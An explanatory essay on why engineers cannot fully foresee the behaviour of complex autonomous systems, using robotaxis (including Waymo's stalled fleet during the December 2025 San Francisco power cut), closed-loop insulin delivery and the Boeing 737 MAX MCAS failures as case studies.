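# Complexity and the limits of engineers' understanding in autonomous medical and transport systems

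## Autonomy, complexity and safety: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person approving each one. Such machines now drive passengers through cities and dose drugs, and engineers have worked for years on robots that would take over parts of an operation from the surgeon. In each case the machine handles many small decisions that a driver, patient, nurse or surgeon used to make. Its makers cannot work out in advance everything it will do, because it has many interacting parts and often includes software that they fitted to data instead of writing line by line. Regulators, hospitals, insurers and passengers must still find a way to judge whether to accept it.

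Two machines illustrate the problem, one from the road and one from medicine. The first, a robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. It uses cameras and other sensors to locate other road users, predicts where they will go, and steers and brakes in response. Companies already run robotaxis in several American and Chinese cities, usually within a part of the city that the company has chosen. When a robotaxi goes wrong, it may harm a pedestrian who never agreed to use it.

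Automated insulin delivery is mainly for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a control program computes a dose, and a small pump delivers it. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system measures the result of each action and uses it to set the next. Too much insulin can leave the wearer unconscious, and too little can also become an emergency, so the system must avoid both overdosing and underdosing, including at night.

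### Four grades of control

Machines vary in how much they do without a person. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, the August 2009 record of a roundtable with people from medicine, transport, defence and computing, gives a convenient scale of four grades, with examples of the first three. In a controlled system, such as an ordinary car, a person has full or partial control. A supervised system, such as a programmed lathe, does what an operator has instructed. An automatic system, such as a lift, carries out a fixed function with no operator. An autonomous system adapts, learns and can make "decisions", a word the academy kept in quotation marks. Transport and diabetes care together include examples of all four grades.

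| Grade | In transport | In diabetes care |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | An ordinary car | A syringe that the patient fills and injects |
| Supervised | Cruise control that holds the speed the driver set | A pump that delivers the hourly rate the patient or doctor programmed |
| Automatic | A driverless train on a closed track, such as London's Docklands Light Railway | A pump that stops whenever the glucose reading falls below a fixed limit |
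| Autonomous | A robotaxi | Automated insulin delivery |

The academy placed these grades on a continuum with no fixed lines between them, and the insulin systems in the bottom row show why. Some adjust to the wearer over days and weeks. Others apply the same formula throughout, and it is doubtful that they learn at all under the academy's wording. Some surgical systems are also hard to classify. The academy reported that European trials would soon begin on one in which the surgeon picks the target and the machine decides the best route to it. The main safety concern is that such machines choose actions without a person approving each one, whether or not they keep learning in use.

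Road engineers use a finer scale of six levels, which the engineering society SAE drew up and Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues summarise in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*. At level 0 the car at most warns the driver, and at level 5 it needs no human at all. A robotaxi is at level 4 because it drives itself, but only within a set area. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one vehicle can change level during a trip. A ship's autonomy can also change during a voyage, since a captain or remote operator may steer closely in a crowded harbour and leave open water to the computers. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a study of drug infusion in intensive care, likewise used four scenarios at different levels of automation. A machine's autonomy can therefore be judged only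 for a particular task at a particular time.

*The journey to an autonomous transport system* (National Engineering Policy Centre, 2020), the summary of a later roundtable, draws a different dividing line. Today's cruise control and automatic train doors are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, whereas autonomous systems adapt to circumstances and may respond differently to the same inputs. The distinction is useful, but it probably misidentifies the source of the difficulty. An image-recognition program whose settings no longer change will usually give the same answer to the same picture, but its makers may be unable to predict its answer to a new one.

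### What makes a system complex

A machine that runs without an operator can still be predictable, as a lift is. Prediction fails because of complexity, a term that has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a study for a safety programme set up by the Royal Academy of Engineering and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not have. A system is complex if some of its behaviour arises from interactions between the parts and nobody could predict that behaviour from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. A system with a huge number of parts is only complicated if engineers can work out everything it might do.

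Emergent behaviour, the broader notion, is behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone. Much of it is harmless and easy to foresee, such as a car's ability to carry a load, which McDermid and colleagues list as an example of emergent behaviour. Their other road example, which is more relevant here, is the waves of braking that can form and travel through dense motorway traffic, although nothing blocks the road and each driver is only reacting to the car in front. Inspecting every car in the queue would not reveal the cause.

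A system does not have to be large to be complex. The standard example, which McDermid and colleagues also use, is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each with eight neighbours. It has only three rules, which a child can apply with a pencil. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, any other live cell dies, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

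One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle. By then it has grown to 116 live cells and produced six small shapes, called gliders, that travel diagonally across the grid, although the rules do not include movement and no cell moves. Conway could not foresee what his own rules allowed. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow for ever and offered fifty dollars for a proof or a disproof. Within months a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money with a pattern that grows for ever by emitting a new glider every thirty steps.

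The Game of Life is also deterministic, so the same starting pattern always produces the same history. Because the rules and the starting pattern together fix everything that follows, the game may not count as a complex system under a strict reading of the definition. Even so, there is no general shortcut for finding out what follows. Mathematicians have shown that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether some other pattern will ever appear. People have to run the game and watch, which takes very little computing. Doing the same for a robotaxi would mean simulating the city as well, including the people in it, and nobody knows the rules that govern them.

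A device's small size is therefore no reason to trust it more. McDermid and colleagues expect small systems that use machine learning to be complex too, especially if they keep learning in operation. The control loop of a pocket-sized insulin pump includes the patient's body, which responds differently after a meal, a run or a bad night's sleep.

Whether a system counts as complex can also depend on where one draws its boundary. An engineer checking whether an automated car performs its functions can treat it as a set of sensors, computers and actuators. For someone assessing a taxi service, the system includes the other traffic and the city's infrastructure. Both boundaries are valid, but a car that looks merely complicated as a set of components may turn out to be complex when the traffic and infrastructure are included.

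### When a part fails and when the whole fails

Two aircraft landings show what this means for accidents. In the first, an example from McDermid and colleagues, a badly made brake seizes, the wheel cannot turn when the aircraft touches down, and the tyre bursts. This is a component failure. Investigators can find the brake, replace it and inspect others from the same factory.

The second landing was at Warsaw in bad weather. An Airbus A320 had touched down, but its control logic, working as specified, classed it as still flying and delayed the ground-braking systems by about ten seconds. McDermid and colleagues call this a systemic failure, in which the whole system fails even though every part may work as specified. They call the type seen at Warsaw "model mismatch" because the machine's representation of the world differed from the pilots'. They group the Boeing 737 MAX crashes with it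 because the unsafe behaviour came from the aircraft and its pilots together.

The two kinds of failure can mix, because a faulty part may trigger a systemic failure. The distinction still matters because it changes what engineers have to look for. Engineers have a standard list of ways a machine's function can fail: it is missing when needed, present when unwanted, or wrong. McDermid and colleagues knew of no comparable list for systemic failures. They proposed a first version and expected others to revise it.

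### The vocabulary of safety

McDermid and colleagues use "harm" to mean physical injury or damage to people's health. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so a rare event that kills many people and a frequent one that bruises a few can both matter. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, a definition Hoem and colleagues share.

A safe system can therefore still hurt someone. Deciding which risks are "unacceptable" also requires a judgement that no measurement can settle. For civil aircraft, the authorities allow no more than one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Robotaxis and insulin pumps also have to be compared with what people would otherwise do, because that carries risks too. The Royal Academy of Engineering complained in 2009 that people tend to compare autonomous systems with perfection and forget the systems they would replace. On that view, a robotaxi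 should be compared with a human driver, and automated insulin delivery with a tired patient calculating doses in the middle of the night.

This is a good point, but it does not settle the question because, as the academy also observed, people react very differently to risks they feel they control and risks that others impose on them. Unlike most people who wear an insulin pump, a cyclist beside a robotaxi has not chosen the machine, and could reasonably ask for more than an improvement on the average driver.

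A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. A robotaxi that has stopped in a fast traffic lane is in a hazardous state even if every approaching driver brakes in time. So is a pump that keeps delivering insulin while the wearer's glucose is already falling. Whether anyone is harmed depends on other conditions, such as a driver looking away or the wearer being asleep.

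A system's operating domain is the set of conditions its makers intend it for, including places, weather, patients and uses. For road vehicles, SAE calls this the "operational design domain". Without a defined domain, the search for hazards has no clear starting point. Hoem and colleagues report that uncertainty about how and where an autonomous ship would operate was a major obstacle to identifying its risks.

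A learned component is software whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing as rules. To show the problem with this, McDermid and colleagues describe a program that looks for pedestrians in video. It might give an 83 per cent probability that part of one frame shows a pedestrian, but in the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, give 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign. Such components are also highly sensitive to the context their training data came from, so a car that leaves its operating domain may be relying on software that was not trained on anything similar.

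Safety assurance means gaining justified confidence that the risk of harm is acceptable. Engineers often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case applies only to that use, so a sound case for robotaxis in a dry, sunny city does not show that they are safe enough in a snowy one.

### The claim that complexity is outrunning engineering

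McDermid and colleagues argued in 2021 that the growth of complexity is "outstripping our engineering methods" and may have brought society to a tipping point, after which familiar levels of safety could become impossible to sustain. If they are right, a safety case for a robotaxi should provide little reassurance. Their claim needs testing, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests.

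Several of the figures measure size. The software in an average passenger car grew from about 10 million to over 100 million lines in ten years, and the paper expected another tenfold increase in the following decade. By the paper's own definition, size does not make a system complex, and the paper acknowledges that it is only one measure. The paper also draws on workshops, a questionnaire and case studies, most of them of accidents or other failures. These cases can show that systemic failures happen, but not that they are becoming more common.

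But the same report also contains evidence that some industries have become remarkably safe while their machines grew more elaborate. Accident rates in civil aviation fell over decades, and road deaths in Britain fell by 35 per cent, to 1,770 a year, in the ten years to June 2018.

The claim is stronger when it rests on the reasons for that record than on counts of lines of code. McDermid and colleagues attribute much of the record to engineers improving proven designs step by step, avoiding the newest technology where lives were at stake, and relying on trained operators with the time and authority to step in. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, and a person wearing an insulin pump is asleep for about a third of the day. Learned components are also new enough that experience with older designs is a poor guide to them.

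The authors thought engineers should keep the old methods, extend them and combine them with new ones. But they also concluded that there are probably systems that nobody should build or release, because no one can assure their safety. They had no general rule for recognising such systems and thought people would have to decide case by case.

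## What autonomy adds to a system

When a system no longer has an operator, sensors, software, maps and often people in another building take over the operator's work, and each of these has to connect to the others. To see how much this adds, it helps to list what the operator did, including things nobody thought of as part of the job, and what now does each one.

### From syringe to closed loop

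A patient who injects insulin is the whole control system. Most take a long-acting insulin once or twice a day to cover the body's background needs, and a fast-acting one at meals. To choose a meal dose they measure their glucose, estimate the carbohydrate on the plate and apply a rule:

*dose = (carbohydrate ÷ grams that one unit covers) + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active*

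The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. Suppose someone has a glucose of 12 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), a target of 6, and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. If one unit covers 10 grams and lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the meal needs 6 units and the correction needs 3. If 1 unit from an earlier injection is still working, the dose is 8 units. Patients also account for things the rule leaves out. They take less insulin before a run, remember that pasta raises their glucose slowly, or notice that the insulin has been lying in the sun.

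A programmed insulin pump calculates meal doses and injects the insulin. It delivers fast-acting insulin all day at programmed hourly rates, which replaces the long-acting injections, and it tracks how much insulin is still active. The wearer still supplies the glucose reading and the carbohydrate estimate, and approves each meal dose. The background rate follows the schedule regardless of the wearer's glucose level.

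In a closed loop, the control program changes the rate after each sensor reading, about every five minutes. Commercial programs differ in their mathematics, and some look half an hour ahead while others look an hour ahead, but a simple version needs only two lines:

*predicted glucose = current glucose + expected change from food and recent trend − (insulin still active × correction factor)*

*extra insulin needed = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor*

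If the same person has a reading of 11, a trend that should add 1, and 2 units still active, the prediction is 11 + 1 − 4 = 8 mmol/L. The wearer therefore needs (8 − 6) ÷ 2 = 1 unit on top of the background rate. The program has the pump deliver only part of that unit, then recalculates after the next reading, so later readings can correct a bad estimate. When the prediction falls below the target, the result is negative, and the pump can slow or stop but cannot remove insulin already under the skin.

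The term for active insulin is needed because fast-acting insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. At 12 mmol/L, the person in the example needs 3 units. Five minutes later their glucose would have barely changed, so a program without the term would order 3 more, reaching a total of 18 units within half an hour.

| Task | Injections | Programmed pump | Closed loop |
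|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring glucose | Patient, several times a day | Patient, several times a day | Sensor, every few minutes |
| Judging where glucose is heading | Patient | Patient | Control program |
| Background insulin | Patient injects long-acting insulin | Pump follows a fixed schedule | Control program varies the rate |
| Correcting a high reading | Patient calculates and injects | Pump calculates, patient approves | Control program, without asking |
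| Covering a meal | Patient estimates, calculates and injects | Patient estimates, pump calculates | Patient usually still reports the meal |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Patient | Patient, with some alarms | Alarms, then the patient |

The patient still has to handle meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, so engineers call most current systems "hybrid" closed loops. The patient also has new jobs, such as replacing sensors, charging devices and responding to alarms. Nothing clearly takes over the patient's old job of checking the sensor's readings. A patient who felt fine might have doubted a strange glucose reading and measured again, but the control program may give insulin based on it.

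### What replaces the driver

A driver's work is harder to list. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual steps in an automated car as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. One of their examples shows what each step has to do. A car is travelling along a city street just after lessons have ended, with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left.

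Sensors replace the driver's eyes. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, describes how Waymo's vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and continuously check the readings against stored maps. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects and a map of free space. The road ahead can be free both on a school street lined with parked vehicles and on a motorway with a queue in the next lane. A human driver slows down on the school street because children may run out from between the parked vehicles. Ullrich and colleagues consider people still better than software at interpreting such scenes, whose meaning can depend on whether it is a weekday or a holiday.

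Prediction software then estimates where everyone else will go, planning software chooses a path and speed, and control software turns the plan into steering and braking commands. The stored map replaces the driver's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and somebody has to keep it up to date. A human driver learns from each near miss, but engineers have to update a robotaxi fleet's software to apply such lessons.

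Taxi drivers also respond to passengers and police. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop, and police officers who direct traffic by voice or gesture. A human driver handles these situations without written instructions, but the developer of an autonomous taxi must specify a response or train the software to produce one.

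Companies employ remote staff to help with situations that are ambiguous to the software. Waymo described its process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of 17 February 2026. The car sends a request, and software matches it with a free agent who has the right training. The agent supplies a fact or a suggestion, such as a path round an obstacle, and then returns to a pool shared by all the cars. Nobody watches any one car continuously. The car stays in control, may reject the advice, and usually resolves its question before the agent replies. Replies take seconds on average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

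### More interfaces, and feedback through the world

A human driver sees, judges and steers without having to convert a judgement into a format that another component can read. When separate components share this work, engineers must define what passes between them. Six components can form 15 pairs and twelve can form 66, so the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of components. Real designs use only some of these connections, but for each one they use, engineers must agree on units, timing and how to handle a missing message. In insulin delivery, the sensor, the control program and the pump may come from different companies.

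A connection can also work perfectly and still pass on the wrong information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the interfaces in driving software "brittle" for this reason. A team may tune its perception software for an object-detection score that has little to do with which objects matter for the next manoeuvre. Prediction software may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. The planner may also receive a late or simplified version of the scene that lacks details from the original camera images.

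The machine's own actions add another difficulty, because they change what it senses next. An insulin system's doses alter the wearer's glucose readings after a delay, while a car's movements alter its view of the road and the behavior of people nearby. Guan and colleagues describe how software trained on good human driving can drift slightly from the path a human would take. Its cameras then show a view that was rare in its training data, so it makes a larger error and may leave the route or collide with something.

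Other road users also react to what an autonomous vehicle does. When a robotaxi wants to merge, its software can predict that the driver behind will make room once it moves over, and Ullrich and colleagues report that such predictions lead to more aggressive driving. Predictions that ignore the robotaxi's own plan make it more passive, and it may wait for a gap that never comes. Researchers are therefore letting prediction and planning influence each other, which means the plan depends on a forecast that depends on the plan. Ullrich and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour can then be impermissible even if every value passed between the modules is permissible. Checking the modules one at a time would not find that fault.

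### Separate modules or one large model

Many of the car's components are also learned. The main design question in the field is now how much of the driving software should be learned as a single piece, and the choice affects what an inspector can see.

In a modular design, each component has its own task and a fixed interface to the next. Ullrich and colleagues explain that this is attractive for safety work because engineers can check one module against its specification and later replace it without checking the whole car again. After a collision with a cyclist, an investigator can look up whether the perception module listed the cyclist and what path the prediction module forecast.

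In end-to-end training, developers instead optimize the software for the final driving. They compare its proposed path with a good path, often one that a human driver took, and adjust the numbers throughout the network to reduce the difference. Early versions went directly from a camera image to a steering angle. But the same view of a junction may require a left or a right turn, depending on the destination, so researchers had to add the route as an input, as Guan and colleagues recount. Many newer systems still represent objects, lanes and forecasts internally, but developers train these representations together to improve the final plan.

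Adjusting the whole system together removes much of the mismatch between modules, because developers no longer optimise each component for a separate score. It also makes failures harder to localise, as Guan and colleagues note. Some systems now produce a written reason for each manoeuvre, but that reason may not be what determined the car's path. An investigator could read that the car slowed for a pedestrian when something else in the image had caused the braking.

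*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that large learned models are displacing modular pipelines as the dominant strategy, both in engineering and commercially. Two months earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had described the state of the art as predominantly modular. Part of the disagreement is about which products count. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* expects a wide commercial launch of supervised systems in 2026 and 2027, in which a person in the car still watches the road. That is weaker evidence about robotaxis, which operate without this supervision.

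Waymo's cars show why the two labels no longer divide the field neatly. Its commercial fleet runs on a large model that the company trains end to end, as Tesla and the British company Wayve do, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) says the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, which other software can use to check its output while the car is driving. The model has a fast part that combines the sensor data and a slower part that interprets unusual scenes using a vision-language model, a type of AI trained on images and text. According to Waymo (2026), the two parts are separate because vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and judge space too poorly to drive on their own.

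| Design | Easier to inspect | Harder to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | What each module received and passed on | Information lost between modules, and circular effects among them |
| One model trained end to end | The driving as a whole, since all training aims at it | Where in the model an error began |
| One model with visible intermediate outputs | Whether the model registered a given object, and whether its path conflicts with it | Whether the visible outputs were what determined the path |

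In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of those competitors hope to catch up with it by using such systems. His preference for visible intermediate outputs is still reasonable, because they give an investigator somewhere to start. They do not guarantee that the car will act safely, since a model can detect a cyclist correctly and still choose a bad path.

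Autonomous systems can be hard to understand even without learned software. Most automated insulin systems on sale use equations that engineers wrote, with a few numbers fitted to the wearer. An inspector can read every line of such a program and still be unable to predict the wearer's glucose after dinner.

### People adapt to the machine

Harel and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties of building autonomous systems would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, partly because people respond to the machines. Pedestrians and drivers may keep further away from a robotaxi than from an ordinary car, or they may be less careful around it, for example by stepping into the road because they expect it to stop. Either habit would change the traffic that the robotaxi has to predict, making recordings from before its arrival a poorer guide. Some people will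 also deliberately look for ways to make the machine go wrong.

People can adapt to an autonomous system through organised training. By December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars, so robotaxis had changed the work of people well outside the company.

Insulin users adapt as well. Some who find their system too cautious report meals they have not eaten to get more insulin. Others estimate carbohydrates less carefully because the program usually corrects the error. Both behaviors are understandable, and the second may be a reasonable trade for an easier life. But the program's records then include meals that never happened and wrong carbohydrate amounts for real ones, and a system that adjusts itself to the wearer may adjust to this false information.

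### Many copies of one driver

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but a company's robotaxis share one software version, so they tend to respond alike to the same unusual conditions. Suppose each of 800 cars has a one in a hundred chance of getting stuck in a given hour. If the causes are unrelated, about eight cars get stuck in a typical hour, scattered across the city. If a single shared cause stops them all, no cars get stuck in 99 hours out of 100, and all 800 get stuck together in the remaining hour. The average is eight an hour in both cases, but a city's tow trucks can cope with eight scattered cars and not with 800 at once.

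San Francisco came closer to the second case on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, however, a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

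Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but the outage produced what the company called "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests formed a backlog, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had managed the early stages without much trouble, but that the requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

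Such a collapse looks sudden because delays stay short until requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. In an invented example, the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes three minutes to reach an agent. A rise in demand of less than a quarter has lengthened the delay from seconds to minutes. Waymo treats the real frequency of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot work out how far demand exceeded capacity that evening.

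The stopped cars may have made matters worse for one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggested that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. He also suspected poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the system can handle. He called this speculation, but Waymo's later account of a backlog is consistent with it.

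Just over 800 robotaxis entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., and Waymo's data record 1,593 stoppages there, so some cars stopped more than once. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of the hearing lists more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stoppages as cars. According to the summary, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. It also reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

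If Waymo's account is right, this was a systemic failure as McDermid and colleagues use the term. The cars stopped and asked for confirmation as designed, and the agents answered, but too many requests came at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, and might well have made the confirmation check look like a sensible precaution. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two readings are compatible, because the company's staffing and procedures are also part of the system.

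Two months after the outage, Waymo described remote advice in a letter to Senator Markey as an aid that its cars mostly turn out not to need, because they resolve most questions on their own. That may be true on an ordinary day, but during the outage on 20 December some cars stayed where they were until they received an answer. A total loss of mobile communications would have been a harder test, and an earthquake could cause one together with a power cut.

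Sharing one software version also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. The update addresses power cuts but not every event that can affect a whole fleet. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked California for new standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

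### When automation makes a system simpler

Driverless metros on closed lines are good evidence that automation does not always add complexity. Their engineers have a much easier problem than the makers of robotaxis. In *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, Sifakis (2018) compares an automatic train shuttle with a self-driving car. The shuttle receives numbers, such as the position and speed of its carriages, and has no street scene to interpret. Its map is a line with stations on it. A controller designed in advance usually guarantees the safety properties, and the computer calculates during the journey only to adapt to the load and make the ride comfortable. The car must cope with a changing number of other road users, goals that may conflict, and traffic rules that are hard to state formally.

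On such a line, removing the driver can simplify the system. Drivers brake differently, and occasionally one misses a signal. A computer that applies the same rule at every station removes that variation, which makes it easier to predict where each train will be. Staff still have to deal with jammed doors and evacuations, but most of the uncertainty is gone.

Much of the simplification in the metro comes from the track rather than the computer, so the metro does not disprove the claim that autonomy adds complexity. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep other people and vehicles out, and a signalling system keeps the trains apart. Robotaxi companies simplify driving a little by choosing which streets to serve. But their cars share those streets with everyone else, and the power cut changed conditions inside the area Waymo had chosen.

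Makers of automated insulin systems cannot shut out disturbances, since users will go on eating, exercising and falling ill. A closed loop can remove the variation in the patient's own attention, because it applies the same rule at three in the morning as at noon. This probably makes many nights simpler for the wearer, even though the engineers have more parts, more connections and a longer chain of feedback to understand.

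## Why designers cannot foresee everything their system will do

Designers can fail to foresee what their machine will do for four reasons. Several teams may each have part of the knowledge without anyone combining it. The people who wanted the machine may never have fully specified what it should do. A learned component may contain no rule that a person can read. And some behaviour appears only once the finished machine is exposed to roads, weather, bodies and people. These problems need different remedies. For example, better communication within a company helps when knowledge is scattered, but it cannot make a neural network readable.

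### Knowledge scattered across teams

Before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, somebody knew nearly every relevant technical fact. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

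Boeing had put larger engines on an older design, and in some manoeuvres the nose tended to rise. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall, meaning they no longer produce enough lift. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle grew too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to stop it.

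MCAS became much stronger during development, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At first it could act only at high speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

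The table shows who knew what about MCAS. Most of the table comes from the committee's report. The two rows on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, come from an investigation by the transport department's inspector general, as Courthouse News reported it.

| Who | What they knew | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff who ran a simulator test in 2012 | A test pilot took over ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never gave this result to the FAA or to airline pilots |
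| A Boeing engineer in December 2015 | One faulty sensor might mislead MCAS | The design kept the single sensor |
| Boeing engineers in June 2016 | A pilot could end up fighting repeated activations | One wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty |
| FAA staff involved in flight tests | Boeing had changed MCAS | Colleagues with other duties did not know |
| FAA certification engineers, and staff who approved pilot training | The original description | They told the inspector general they were unaware of the revision |
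| Airline pilots | The general procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself | Their manuals did not describe MCAS |

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved a stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask whether the company could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

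Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone is harsh, but a more technical panel also found the knowledge fragmented. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents, and did not update some of them as the design changed. The rules encouraged this piecemeal treatment. A manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft must show that the changed areas, and the areas they affect, meet the requirements. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects.

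Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. That is compatible with the inspector general's findings, because the people at the FAA who knew were not the ones deciding about certification and training.

Keeping better records would have solved only part of the problem. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function. The committee's staff found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone, but either way the company had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. The inspector general later blamed weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and certification processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of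 MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Members of the technical review recommended that manufacturers assess each function at the level of the whole aircraft and have safety staff who are independent of the designers and can influence the design.

### A goal that nobody fully specified

Sharing every document would not help if none of them contained the right goal. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use "semantic gap" to mean a difference between the function people intend and the one engineers specify. The study by McDermid and colleagues, which Burton co-wrote, extends the idea to what engineers build and treats such gaps as legal and ethical problems as well as technical ones.

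Rueß and Burton give three reasons why designers cannot foresee everything a system will do. The places where the machine works may be too varied to describe, and the machine may be too hard to predict. It may also take over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to write down. If a city wanted its robotaxis to drive "considerately", for example, an engineer would have to turn this into numbers, such as how long a car may hold up a bus while it waits for a cyclist.

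A specification can be wrong even when engineers prove that the machine meets it. Rueß and Burton discuss an automatic emergency brake, EB, and a set S of states that the engineers know to be safe. The requirement is

*EB(S) ⊆ S*

which means that braking from any state in S always leads to another state in S. Suppose the engineers define S by the distance to the car in front and forget the lorry close behind. Their proof could be free of errors, and the brake could still cause a crash. The mistake lies in the choice of S, which the proof takes for granted.

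Targets for insulin systems have the same weakness. A common clinical target is a glucose level between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L for at least 70 per cent of the day. A wearer may also want a somewhat higher level before a run, or a night without alarms. A program can meet the target without satisfying either wish. Several makers have since closed part of this gap by extending the specification with an exercise setting that raises the target for a few hours.

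In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Héder (2020) compares a driver's decisions with those of a driverless car's makers. The driver decides on the spot, with the street in view, but the makers have to decide months or years earlier, when they can imagine or simulate only some of the situations the car will meet. Héder calls this the "design-time knowledge gap" and attributes it partly to the car's unpredictable surroundings and partly to the car itself, whose behaviour its designers cannot fully predict.

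Héder mainly criticizes the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people choose whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The survey had collected over 40 million decisions by the time he wrote. Each question presents two certain outcomes, whereas a real car can only estimate what is in front of it, how far it will travel before stopping and which way a pedestrian will jump. Héder accepts that the survey reveals people's moral preferences, but he argues that engineers cannot build its answers directly into a car.

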